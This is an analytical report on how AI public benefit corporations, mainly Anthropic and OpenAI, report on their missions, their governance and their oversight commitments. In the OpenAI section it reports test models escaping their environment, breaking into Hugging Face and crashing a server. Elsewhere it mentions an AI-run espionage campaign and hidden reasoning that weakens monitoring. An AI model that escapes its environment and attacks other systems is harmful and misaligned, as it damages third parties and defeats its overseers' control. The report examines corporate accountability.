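TNW reports a more ordinary failure, which Anthropic disclosed itself. The company ran 133 million conversations with contractors while its filters against bioweapons were off. According to the same article, Anthropic accepts in one of its risk reports that its models may give significant help to relevant threat actors, though not enough to cross its current threshold. Anthropic made these admissions in a separate series of documents about catastrophic risk. An investor or a member of the public who wanted a full picture of the first pillar would have to read those documents as well as the Public Benefit Report.

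Daniela Amodei's overall verdict is "significant progress", and each of the five chapters is supposed to include its own verdict, according to the heading above them. But progress toward "solved" is difficult to score because the problem grows along with the models. As Lindsey's point about hidden reasoning illustrates, a monitoring method that worked well on last year's Claude may work less well on this year's, even though the method itself is no worse. Anthropic could truthfully report that it solved more safety problems in 2026 than in any earlier year and also that more of them remained at the end of the year.

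Anthropic states an objective for the first pillar and promises an assessment. Any standards, and any facts based on them, would have to appear on pages 5 to 7.

### The other four pillars

Daniela Amodei writes that Anthropic has "direct control over outcomes" in some areas, and that in others it will succeed only by working with people, organizations and governments. The remaining pillars are mostly in the second group. They are harder to report on because the world could reach one of these goals without Anthropic's help, or miss it despite the company's best work.

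**Safety practice and law.** The second pillar is "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law." The goal is for AI developers everywhere to "follow safe development and deployment practices", with industry norms sustaining those practices and regulation enforcing them. Toward this goal, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that educates the public about AI and supports safeguards, and Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million in July. Neither donation may be used to influence the election of any candidate.

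SB 53, a California law that makes large AI developers publish their safety frameworks, is a better candidate for an outcome than donations, which are activities. In a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic played a "key role" in the law when this was politically risky, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He adds that many other parties were involved, which makes it hard to say what would have happened without Anthropic.

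Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden a good deal of state law, and Mowshowitz doubts that passing it would clearly have been better than passing nothing. Calvin's list also includes the company's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better, but defends dropping the commitment as necessary for flexibility. That defense is hard to reconcile with this pillar. If a company that supports safety rules finds a binding promise too rigid for itself, "universal practice" will probably have to come from the law, which makes the details of the draft bill more important than the donations.

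The third pillar is "AI strengthens democracy and global stability." Anthropic wants democracies to "hold the lead in AI" and to use it in ways that benefit the public and make peace more likely. It has supported export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China, both of which Dario Amodei counts among the company's costly choices. Anthropic also says its work with public and private partners allowed it to quickly disrupt a cyber espionage campaign organized largely by AI. This is an outcome that the partners could in principle confirm.

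This pillar's connection to the charter is the most debatable, because the charter commits Anthropic to benefiting humanity and does not mention democracies. Anthropic's goal rests on the assumption that everyone, including people who live under other governments, is better off if democracies lead. Many people find that plausible, but it is a political judgment that can't be tested by counting disrupted attacks.

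The third pillar can also conflict with the first, because holding a lead means building powerful models quickly. Calvin complains about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei answers that the company's strategy has always been a "race to the top", raising the bar for the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that this works far better from the frontier. The argument has some force, since rivals are more likely to copy a leader than a straggler. But Anthropic also makes money by being at the frontier, so the strategy it justifies as a public benefit is also in its commercial interest. A board that reported honestly on both pillars would have to describe a time when they conflicted.

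The fourth pillar, "AI expands prosperity and human flourishing", combines "unprecedented economic growth" with the hope that the resulting wealth "empowers every person to pursue a good life". Whether people can pursue a good life is much harder to measure than growth. If the foreword's stories about a fan-made video game add-on and an evening in the kitchen fit any pillar, it is this one.

Anthropic has been fairly frank about the risk outside the report. When it announced its Public Benefit Fund, it wrote that AI could cause instability for many workers, that it had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing the problem, and that "bolder approaches may be needed". The last remark is close to an admission that the $200 million will not be enough. A better measure of progress than the amount committed would be the pay and employment of people whose work Claude can do. If Claude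 replaces a worker, growth may rise, which would count as progress under the first half of the goal, but the lost job would count as a failure under the second.

The fifth pillar is "AI's benefits are shared by everyone." Below it, Anthropic writes that AI brings "transformative benefits that reach people everywhere" and that the opportunities it creates "are distributed", but does not say how. A very unequal distribution would satisfy the words "are distributed", though not the pillar's title.

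Anthropic has more concrete goals for its program for nonprofit and public uses of Claude. It wants to enable every child to read, write and reason, and to make surviving an illness depend on "medicine rather than geography". It chose health, science, education and economic opportunity because it thinks they offer both quick results and a large humanitarian benefit. That is a sensible way to pick projects, but the results will probably look better than AI's overall effect on poor countries. The Congo and Burkina Faso examples show that Claude reaches places with few resources, but not what share of the benefit those places get.

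None of the four goals contains a quantity or a deadline. The table applies the remaining elements of a Delaware statement to them. The standards in the second column are examples a board could adopt, not Anthropic's own. The facts come from the foreword and the company's other publications. Any assessment of the individual pillars would be in the chapters.

| Pillar | A standard that would test it | Facts that Anthropic has made public | Kind of evidence |
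|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Safety practice and law | Share of leading developers with enforceable safety duties | $40 million to Public First Action; work on SB 53 | Activity, and a share in one outcome |
| 3. Democracy and stability | Months between the best models of democracies and of other states | Support for export controls; a disrupted espionage campaign | Activity and one outcome |
| 4. Prosperity | Pay and employment in the jobs most exposed to AI | $200 million for labor-market effects; survey of 81,000 users | Activity and personal stories |
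| 5. Shared benefits | Results in poor countries, compared with places that lack the tools | Faster Ebola reports; dashboards in Burkina Faso | Activity and one outcome |

No row includes evidence of an effect. This weakness is common in corporate reporting, and measuring effects is expensive, but two cases would be fairly cheap to study. The International Rescue Committee could introduce dashboards at some clinics a few months before others and compare the two groups. Software defenders could split a list of programs between Claude and their usual tools.

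### A public report or a stockholder statement?

Anthropic does not call the report a stockholder statement on its web page, nor does Daniela Amodei in the part of the foreword described above. She writes instead that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work." But Delaware requires no particular title or format, so Anthropic could give the report to its stockholders as the required statement if it contains the four elements. If the two-year reporting periods began in 2021, the next statement is due around 2027, and next year's edition could be that statement.

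If the company does mean to use the report in this way, the wording on its web page matters. Anthropic writes there that its status requires it to balance the interests of shareholders "with the benefit to the broader public". That leaves out the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, who could be worse off even in a year when the public as a whole gained. They include the owner of a computer system that Claude broke into and a translator who lost work to Claude.

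Neither the web page nor that part of the foreword mentions a third-party standard or outside assurance, which is a signed opinion from an independent firm that the figures are right. Delaware makes both optional. Anthropic seems to use its own standard, since Daniela Amodei promises to explain "how we define success". Experts told Ortutay that the company's arrangements give it wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

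Ortutay recalls that Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus. The motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning it. Anthropic's charter is legally binding, but its public benefit clause does not include the five pillars, so the company can reword or drop one before the next edition without asking stockholders. Anthropic plans to add to its online record over time. Readers in 2027 can judge progress properly only if the 2026 goals and figures stay online unchanged beside the new ones, as the old red-teaming goal has.

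### The trustees' commentary

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's commentary starts on page 17 and runs at most two pages, since the appendix starts on page 19. Delaware law did not require Anthropic to include it. It is the most promising part of the report for a skeptical reader because the trustees have no financial stake in the company. This section does not establish what the trustees endorse, question or omit.

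In a July 2026 announcement about the economist Ben Bernanke, Anthropic described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". To serve as a check on the report, the trustees' commentary would need to do more than introduce it or offer thanks. For example, the trustees could state which figures they had tested and how, or name a pillar on which they would have given the company a lower mark.

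According to TNW, the Trust can now also demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports, which cover much of the same ground as the first pillar, but it had not requested one when the article was published. It may have good reasons, since the power is new and such an audit would need experts with access to sensitive material. Until the trustees use that power or do some testing of their own, their commentary is an informed opinion on Anthropic's figures rather than an audit.

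## What has OpenAI disclosed since it became a public benefit corporation?

Anthropic chose to publish its Public Benefit Report, whereas OpenAI promised two state attorneys general that OpenAI Group PBC would report to the public on its mission every year. Web and news searches on December 6, 2026 found no such report from OpenAI, though the searches were not exhaustive.

### From nonprofit to PBC

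OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 it ran its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. On October 28, 2025, that company became a Delaware PBC, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC through Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The PBC's charter states the same mission as the nonprofit's. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives that mission as "ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most jobs at least as well as people can.

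OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with charitable projects and no control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both oversee charities, and Delaware's represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, in this case everyone. After nearly a year of talks with their offices, OpenAI made what its restructuring announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, calls "several changes". The attorneys general then agreed not to object. Their conditions are in a California memorandum and a Delaware statement, known together as the restructuring agreements. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that, as a result, charitable assets would go to their intended purpose, safety would have priority, and OpenAI would stay in California.

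### When the reports fall due

Delaware law gives OpenAI Group two years to send its first stockholder statement. If the period runs from the company's formation, the deadline is about October 28, 2027. The company could send a statement sooner without telling outsiders. The OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, will receive the statement and could publish it unless it has agreed to keep it confidential.

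A PBC's charter or bylaws can require it to issue its stockholder statements earlier or make them public. The coalition Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, studied the new charter for its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* describes the clauses on safety and on removing directors but mentions none on stockholder statements. The coalition was writing mainly about control of the company, so it could have left one out. The bylaws, which OpenAI can keep private, could also contain such a requirement.

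The restructuring agreements are stricter than the statute. Paragraph 17 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) commits the PBC to "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". The Delaware statement contains the same commitment, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), although the Delaware Department of Justice left it out of the commitments listed in its press release.

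The memorandum doesn't set a date for the first report. Not For Private Gain counts a year from the restructuring, which makes the report due in late October 2026. On that reading, a report not published by December 6 was more than five weeks late. OpenAI could argue that annual reports usually come out some months after the year they cover, so a report on 2026 would be on time if it appeared in early 2027. That is a generous reading of "at least annually", since the public would have waited at least 14 months for the first report.

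OpenAI may have drafted a report, or shown a draft to the attorneys general, but neither would satisfy a promise of "fully public" reports. It may also have published something under another name that it regards as the report, since the memorandum doesn't specify a title, format or length.

Paragraph 17 also specifies very little about what the mission report must contain. It requires a demonstration of progress but none of the four elements of a stockholder statement, and it has no provision for a year without progress. A stockholder statement must also cover the interests of anyone the company materially affects, such as a business that its models hacked, while the mission report could discuss only humanity as a whole. OpenAI could meet both duties with one document by including the four elements and those interests in its public mission report and sending it to stockholders.

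### Who receives information under the agreements

Paragraph 17 is one of several terms in the memorandum that produce information. Under most of the others, the information goes to the state or the Foundation. Several of these terms concern the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

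| Information | Who receives it | Must OpenAI publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly report on progress toward the mission | Everyone | Yes |
| The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles | Everyone | Yes |
| The contract that gives the committee its approval right, and material amendments | California's attorney general | No |
| Advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | California's attorney general | No |
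| 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to certain major changes | California's attorney general | No |
| Meetings, with information on operations and progress | California's attorney general | No |
| Papers and meetings of the PBC's board | The committee's chair | No |
| Access to research, models and staff | The Foundation | No |

In the OpenAI Charter, which is separate from the charter it filed with Delaware, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that this promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the charter filed with the state. The filed charter does not include it.

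The 21-day notice is required before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change in its mission, a cut in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must include all the material facts. If it doesn't, the attorney general can treat it as not received, in which case the 21 days don't begin. He may also hire experts to review the transaction at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

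Under the memorandum, members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee "will be available" to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from the PBC every quarter, or more often if needed. Accepting every offer would have given his office six meetings in the first year. Not For Private Gain found nothing public about how many took place or what they covered. The memorandum neither requires nor forbids the attorney general to publish what he learns.

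Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, doesn't sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all meetings of the board and its committees. He also receives the information the board regularly gets and anything else it is given about safety and security. What he learns this way depends on what managers tell the board. If they don't recognize or report a problem, he won't automatically hear about it, and he and his committee would have to ask.

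The Foundation's access to research and staff is formally broader. The PBC must provide, free of charge, what the Foundation reasonably requires for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what that includes. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so mostly the same people would be on both sides of a dispute.

California's attorney general is better placed to learn of changes to the committee's powers than of how the committee uses them. The Foundation would have to notify him before taking away the committee's power to delay models. But suppose that in spring 2027 the committee makes OpenAI hold back a model for a month while engineers fix a security flaw. Kolter and the PBC's managers would know. The attorney general might hear of it at the next quarterly meeting, though the memorandum doesn't oblige OpenAI to notify him.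 The public would find out only if OpenAI chose to disclose the delay, in its yearly report or elsewhere.

Something close to the first case has already happened. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony, given in a case about something else, is the best public evidence that the committee does its job. Outsiders still lack details about why the committee asked for the two delays.

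### The September 2026 review

A little over ten months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements point by point. Its authors work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and include Nathan Calvin, who has criticized Anthropic. Without special access, they compared each commitment with what OpenAI had published, press reports and the transcript of the Musk trial. They graded 20 commitments, leaving out the standard contractual terms and the clause on hiring experts.

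| Grade | Commitments | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters, Class N control, the unchanged mission, publishing the OpenAI Charter, the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general, 21-day notices, the committee's approval right, training for directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
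| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Putting the mission first on safety, resources for the Foundation, a majority of independent directors |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the Foundation, the yearly public report |

Not For Private Gain did not find that OpenAI had clearly broken any commitment, but it confirmed only five as kept. Its presumption that OpenAI kept eight others rests mostly on an absence of bad news, which is weak evidence when the activity is confidential. For example, California's attorney general should have a copy of the contract that creates the committee's approval right, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or confirmed that it is in force. The committee's wider powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. The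 memorandum quotes the resolution, but the document isn't public either.

The most serious doubt concerns the rule that the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and that it casts doubt on whether the company puts safety first.

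The argument has a gap, however. The memorandum requires the PBC's charter to contain the rule, and the charter does. Whether directors obeyed the rule depends on what they considered, and a person can make a careless decision without thinking about money. It also isn't clear that the decision to resume testing reached a director. Board minutes or the committee's correspondence could settle this, but neither is public. They could also show whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, which matters more for oversight. OpenAI has announced only that the committee will oversee the investigation.

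There is similar doubt about resources. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation has any staff to help oversee the PBC. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive by September. The members of the Safety and Security Committee are part-time. These seem like few resources for a committee that can stop the release of some of the world's most capable models. But the PBC only has to supply what the Foundation reasonably requires. If the Foundation's board never asked for a safety staff, the PBC may have kept its promise, and the fault would lie with the Foundation. The contract between them might settle this, but it is confidential.

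The critics' facts about directors' independence are better supported than their claim that OpenAI breached its commitment. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was the only board member who worked for OpenAI. Six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time, including Altman, had commercial ties to the company or its market. Two of them run banks that are OpenAI customers. Under the memorandum, the PBC's board decides which relationships compromise a director's judgment, so it can meet the commitment by ruling that directors are independent. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose the standard it uses and which directors meet it.

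The promise on teenagers also requires little. OpenAI must "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, and it has introduced parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The critics rated OpenAI only partly compliant because plaintiffs and outside experts claim the measures are inadequate. The measures may well be inadequate, but the memorandum doesn't set a safety standard for them to meet.

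Not For Private Gain also examined two safety policies that OpenAI has published. The Preparedness Framework sets out how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI says it reviews the framework at least once a year. The version in place in September 2026 dated from April 2025 and did not account for the split between the Foundation and the PBC, or for the committee's power to halt a release. In May 2026, OpenAI added a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and the EU's code of practice. The older policy covers models that OpenAI uses only internally and provides for outside testing. The newer one mostly covers models released to customers, and under it OpenAI "may" ask outsiders for input. The difference matters because California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer policy. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would update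 the older one.

These disclosures are useful, as are the incident reports that OpenAI began to publish in 2026. But Not For Private Gain asks for a yearly mission report with facts that neither policy contains. It asks OpenAI to define "safety and security", the phrase that determines the scope of the committee's authority. It also asks when the committee has used its powers, how managers informed it of incidents, and for figures on its funding and staff that readers can compare from year to year. Most of these facts would be easy to provide, since OpenAI only has to look them up.

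### After the review

OpenAI has since made progress on one of the two open commitments, the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation. On September 9, 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published around the first anniversary of the restructuring, accepts that his appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

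The appointment clearly fits Delaware's version, which calls for two such directors within a year. Under California's slightly different wording, "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means serving in October 2025, a newcomer doesn't count, and one of the existing directors should have left the PBC's board. If it means serving at the deadline, Christiano counts. The second reading is more natural given the aim of the clause, and even the critics haven't pressed the first.

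The searches on December 6, 2026 found no direct reply to the review from OpenAI or either attorney general, though any of them may have replied in private. California's attorney general has sued over the Hugging Face attack itself. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses both the Foundation and OpenAI Group of endangering the public by testing models they knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The legal grounds on its first page are unfair competition and nuisance, not a breach of the memorandum. Still, a lawsuit can make public documents that the memorandum would have left in a state office, as the Musk trial made Kolter's testimony public.

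### What the nonprofit's tax filings reveal

The Foundation must make its annual tax returns public, and they contain more financial information than anything the PBC has to publish. The New York Times obtained the 2025 return, the first since the restructuring, and reported on it on December 1, 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the Times article at length. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By December 31 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, which make it the largest American charity by estimated assets.

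If the Foundation still owned 26% at that date, the first figure implies that OpenAI was worth about $539 billion. The second figure probably refers to a warrant, a right to receive additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI had called the warrant "significant" without giving the number of shares, and in 2025 Not For Private Gain argued that this made it impossible to judge whether the nonprofit had received a fair price for what it gave up. The tax return isn't enough to settle that question, but it gives critics a number to start from.

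The return also records about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations in 2025. The Foundation had $167 billion in assets at the end of that year, but it acquired most of them in the last ten weeks and can't easily spend shares, so 2026 will be a better test of its giving. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.6% of those assets. A private foundation would normally have to pay out around 5%, or more than $8 billion, but that rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation.

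Each return includes a short description of the nonprofit's mission, and Willison collected the versions for 2016 through 2024. The first described a goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the 2024 version, which became public in November 2025, no longer contains the word "safely". The legally binding mission is in the nonprofit's charter and stayed the same under the restructuring agreements, so the *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the edit when it treats it as the removal of safety from the mission. The edit is a fair reason to ask what OpenAI now wants to emphasize, but it didn't change the directors' duties.

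OpenAI Group has no comparable duty. In June, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the company was worth $852 billion and had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making. Outsiders can look up what the Foundation gave away in a given year, but they have no right to know what OpenAI Group spent on safety research or computing power that year. The stockholder statement may not include those figures, since the board chooses what to measure.

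Tax returns have their own limits as a check on the mission. The returns for 2024 and 2025 each arrived about 11 months after the year ended, and they describe the Foundation mainly as a shareholder and grantmaker. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described it similarly at the Musk trial, calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and testifying that the PBC "ensures safety". Readers can tell from a return whether the Foundation is generous, but not how often the Safety and Security Committee met or what it decided.

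### The unpublished prospectus

OpenAI has also drafted a prospectus, which would have to explain its structure to investors. On June 8, 2026, it announced that it had confidentially filed with the SEC for a share offering. O'Brien reported that OpenAI announced the filing because it expected the news to leak, and that it had not decided when to go ahead. In August, the company's finance chief told employees that OpenAI would be publicly traded in 2027 or sooner. The searches on December 6 found no public prospectus, so outsiders don't know how the draft describes the public benefit.

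SEC rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Anthropic published its filing about five months after submitting the draft. OpenAI has already taken longer, but it had said it might not hurry.

The main thing to look for will be whether the Foundation keeps its powers. Other stockholders can already remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. OpenAI generally needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors. If OpenAI wants to reduce the rights of the Class N stock, the Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice, so he could learn of the change before prospective investors do.

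OpenAI's prospectus should also contain a starker warning than Anthropic's, which describes only the balancing duty. OpenAI would have to tell investors that its directors are barred from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. Investors would want to know how many decisions that covers, and OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to define "safety and security" in the prospectus, even if the company has still not defined it in a public report.

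## What do other AI benefit corporations publish?

At least three smaller AI companies call themselves public benefit corporations: Inflection AI, Goodfire and Apollo Research. A web search for each on December 6, 2026 found no published stockholder statement or benefit report. The companies may have written some without publishing them. If they are Delaware companies, they do not have to publish the statements they send to stockholders, and Apollo's first would not be due until about 2028.

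### The smaller companies

In *An Inflection point*, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) announced Inflection's chatbot, Pi, and explained why they had made the company a PBC. They quote its specific public benefit: to develop AI products that "improve human well-being and productivity" while respecting individual freedoms, serving the common good and benefiting current and future generations. They don't name the state of incorporation, but they describe the balancing duty in almost the same words as Delaware law.

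In December 2025, Inflection AI still referred to its "public benefit mission" in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025). By then it described the mission as creating models that combine emotional intelligence with raw intelligence, which is closer to a product description than a public benefit. Inflection published the statement because California law requires a summary of training data. Outsiders can therefore learn that its datasets total 4 or 5 petabytes, but not whether its board thinks Pi has improved anyone's well-being.

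Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. When it announced its first funding round, it described itself as a PBC "dedicated to advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems". Its *About Us* page still mentioned the status in September 2025. By May 2026, Goodfire had rewritten the page to include a mission but no legal form, although one of its investors, Salesforce Ventures, was still calling it a PBC in June. The omission is more likely to come from the rewrite than from a change of status, but xAI gave up its benefit corporation status without announcing it, so Goodfire's status is worth checking.

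Ann Lipton, a law professor at Tulane University, argues in an article carried by ThePrint that the only reason to become a benefit corporation is "the declaration to the public". If she is right, a company that stops mentioning its status has little reason to keep it.

Apollo Research tests AI models for dangerous behavior and is building tools to monitor AI agents. In January 2026, it announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor and becoming a PBC because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply (Apollo Research, 2026). Its mission is to reduce extreme risks from the most advanced AI systems.

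Apollo has also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, so its only mission director was the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. On a board of up to six, mission directors would hold at most a third of the votes, too few to make the company publish a benefit statement if the other directors objected. Apollo didn't promise such a statement in its announcement.

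Apollo Research has a habit of reporting on its own work. It published a progress report, *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), before it became a PBC, and in November 2026 it described a four-month pilot in which six evaluators worked with OpenAI. Apollo could turn such reports into a stockholder statement by adding the board's objectives and standards and an assessment of whether it met them.

| | Inflection AI | Goodfire | Apollo Research |
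|---|---|---|---|
| State | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Stated public benefit | Human well-being and productivity, with wide benefits for current and future generations | Understanding of advanced AI (company description, not charter wording) | Lower extreme risks from advanced AI (mission, not charter wording) |
| Formation | Founded in 2022; a PBC by March 2023 | Founded in 2024 | PBC announced in January 2026 |
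| First statement due, under Delaware's rule | Between 2024 and March 2025 | During 2026 | About January 2028 |
| Public material | Post quoting the public benefit; training data summary | Company pages on its mission and research | Announcement of the change; research and project reports |
| Benefit statement found on December 6, 2026 | None | None | None |

Goodfire's founding year comes from Wing, another investor, and its due date assumes it has been a PBC since its founding. The dates matter most for Inflection, which would owe its stockholders a second statement by March 2027 at the latest.

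All three due dates assume Delaware law. In a state with a rule like Nevada's, a missing public report could be a breach.

Thinking Machines Lab isn't in the table because neither the company nor a state filing confirms its status. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025. A March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *Thinking Machines Lab* describes it as a PBC, which may well be right. On its home page, the company promises to publish technical posts, papers and code frequently, but does not give its legal form. It released its first model for broad use in July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). A search on December 6 found no benefit statement from it either. If it has been a Delaware PBC since its founding, its first statement would be due in February 2027.

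Luthien, a small AI safety firm, does name its state, Delaware. It announced that it would form a PBC there to take over from its nonprofit, partly because a start-up program it joined in early 2026 accepts only for-profit companies. The announcement describes only a plan, so Luthien isn't in the table either.

### What a search can establish

This roster relies on company websites, investors' pages and press reports, not on state registers or the companies' charters, which would be better evidence. A charter would show which state's law applies, the exact wording of the public benefit, and whether the charter itself requires the company to publish its statements.

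Anyone can look for a named company's charter, but finding all the AI companies with this status is much harder. The Grunin Center confirmed nearly 7,000 benefit corporations using public data from 13 jurisdictions. In 16 other states, including Delaware and Nevada, it found individual examples but no comprehensive public list. Some states sell the data, and others have registers with limited search functions. The table is probably missing some AI companies, especially small ones that don't advertise their status.

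Press reports can also be out of date. *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) named xAI as an AI company that had chosen to be a PBC, about a year after xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status.

None of these sources, not even a complete set of charters, would reveal a statement that a company sent only to its stockholders. An outsider could ask the company or one of its investors for a copy, but neither would have to provide it.

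### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the most systematic outside comparison of AI companies' legal structures, covers nine companies and none of these smaller firms. The Institute chose the nine mainly by their models' ranking on a public leaderboard in April, their continued investment in advanced AI, and their region. Goodfire and Apollo mostly study models that other companies build, so they would be unlikely to qualify however well they reported.

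One of the index's 37 indicators, "Company Structure & Mandate", covers whether a company's legal form, ownership and directors' duties allow it to put safety ahead of short-term financial pressure. The Institute lists PBC status as one of the binding mechanisms that can help, along with limits on investors' returns and governing bodies with real power. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a detailed entry. The entries for six of the other seven companies contain little more than the words "For-profit company", and xAI's entry describes how it lost its PBC status.

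The evidence is uneven. Anthropic's entry, carried over from summer 2025, cites the company's own explanation of its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its announcement of a new trustee. OpenAI's entry relies mostly on the company's web pages, with press reports for the dispute over its restructuring. It also repeats an older passage about a cap on investors' returns, although O'Brien and Beaty had reported that OpenAI planned to remove the cap. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

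Expert reviewers grade the indicator only as part of a broader category, governance and accountability. The category's other three indicators all concern whistleblowing, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, so the grades don't show how much credit a company got for being a PBC. Anthropic got a B in this category, OpenAI got a C, and Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary for-profit company, got a C-minus.

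For disclosure, the more important gap is that the Institute doesn't mention stockholder statements in its entries for Anthropic and OpenAI. In xAI's entry, it quotes Nevada's reporting rule but doesn't record whether xAI ever published a report. The Institute could easily fix this by using the survey it already sends to companies to ask when they last gave their stockholders a statement on their public benefit and whether it may publish that statement.

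### A listed company that publishes its results

Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, has a longer record than any AI developer. In February 2021, it became the first listed company to convert from an ordinary Delaware corporation to a PBC. Veeva promises on its website to report on its public benefit "annually and publicly", which is more than Delaware requires.

Veeva's charter names two benefits: making the industries it serves more productive, and creating high-quality jobs where it operates. Veeva's *2023 Public Benefit Corporation Report* (2023) divides these into four objectives set by the board. The productivity objectives are to make clinical trials faster, cheaper and more accessible, and to give customers more choice. The jobs objectives are to have a workforce of 10,000 by 2025, and to end American employers' use of non-compete agreements, which stop people from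 leaving to work for a rival, by 2030. The report gives examples of what the company did that year under each objective.

| Measure | 2023 report | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials that have used Veeva's data-collection software | Over 500 | More than 1,000 | More than 1,400 |
| Use of SiteVault, its software for trial sites | Over 5,000 sites signed up | Over 7,000 sites signed up | More than 10,000 active users |
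| Employees added in the year | Over 1,250 | 428 | 119 |
| Employees at year end | Over 6,700 | More than 7,100 | Close to 7,300 |
| Employment objective | 10,000 by 2025 | 10,000 by 2025, but not expected | No number |

The employment target best shows how the company handles failure. Veeva's *2024 Public Benefit Corporation Report* (2024) kept the target in the heading but said underneath that the company did not expect to reach it. Veeva's *2025 Public Benefit Corporation Report* (2025) drops the number. It gives the objective as continuing to create high-quality jobs "for the long term" and explains that the company doesn't project specific hiring targets. It doesn't mention the earlier target of 10,000 or that Veeva ended the year more than 2,500 short of it.

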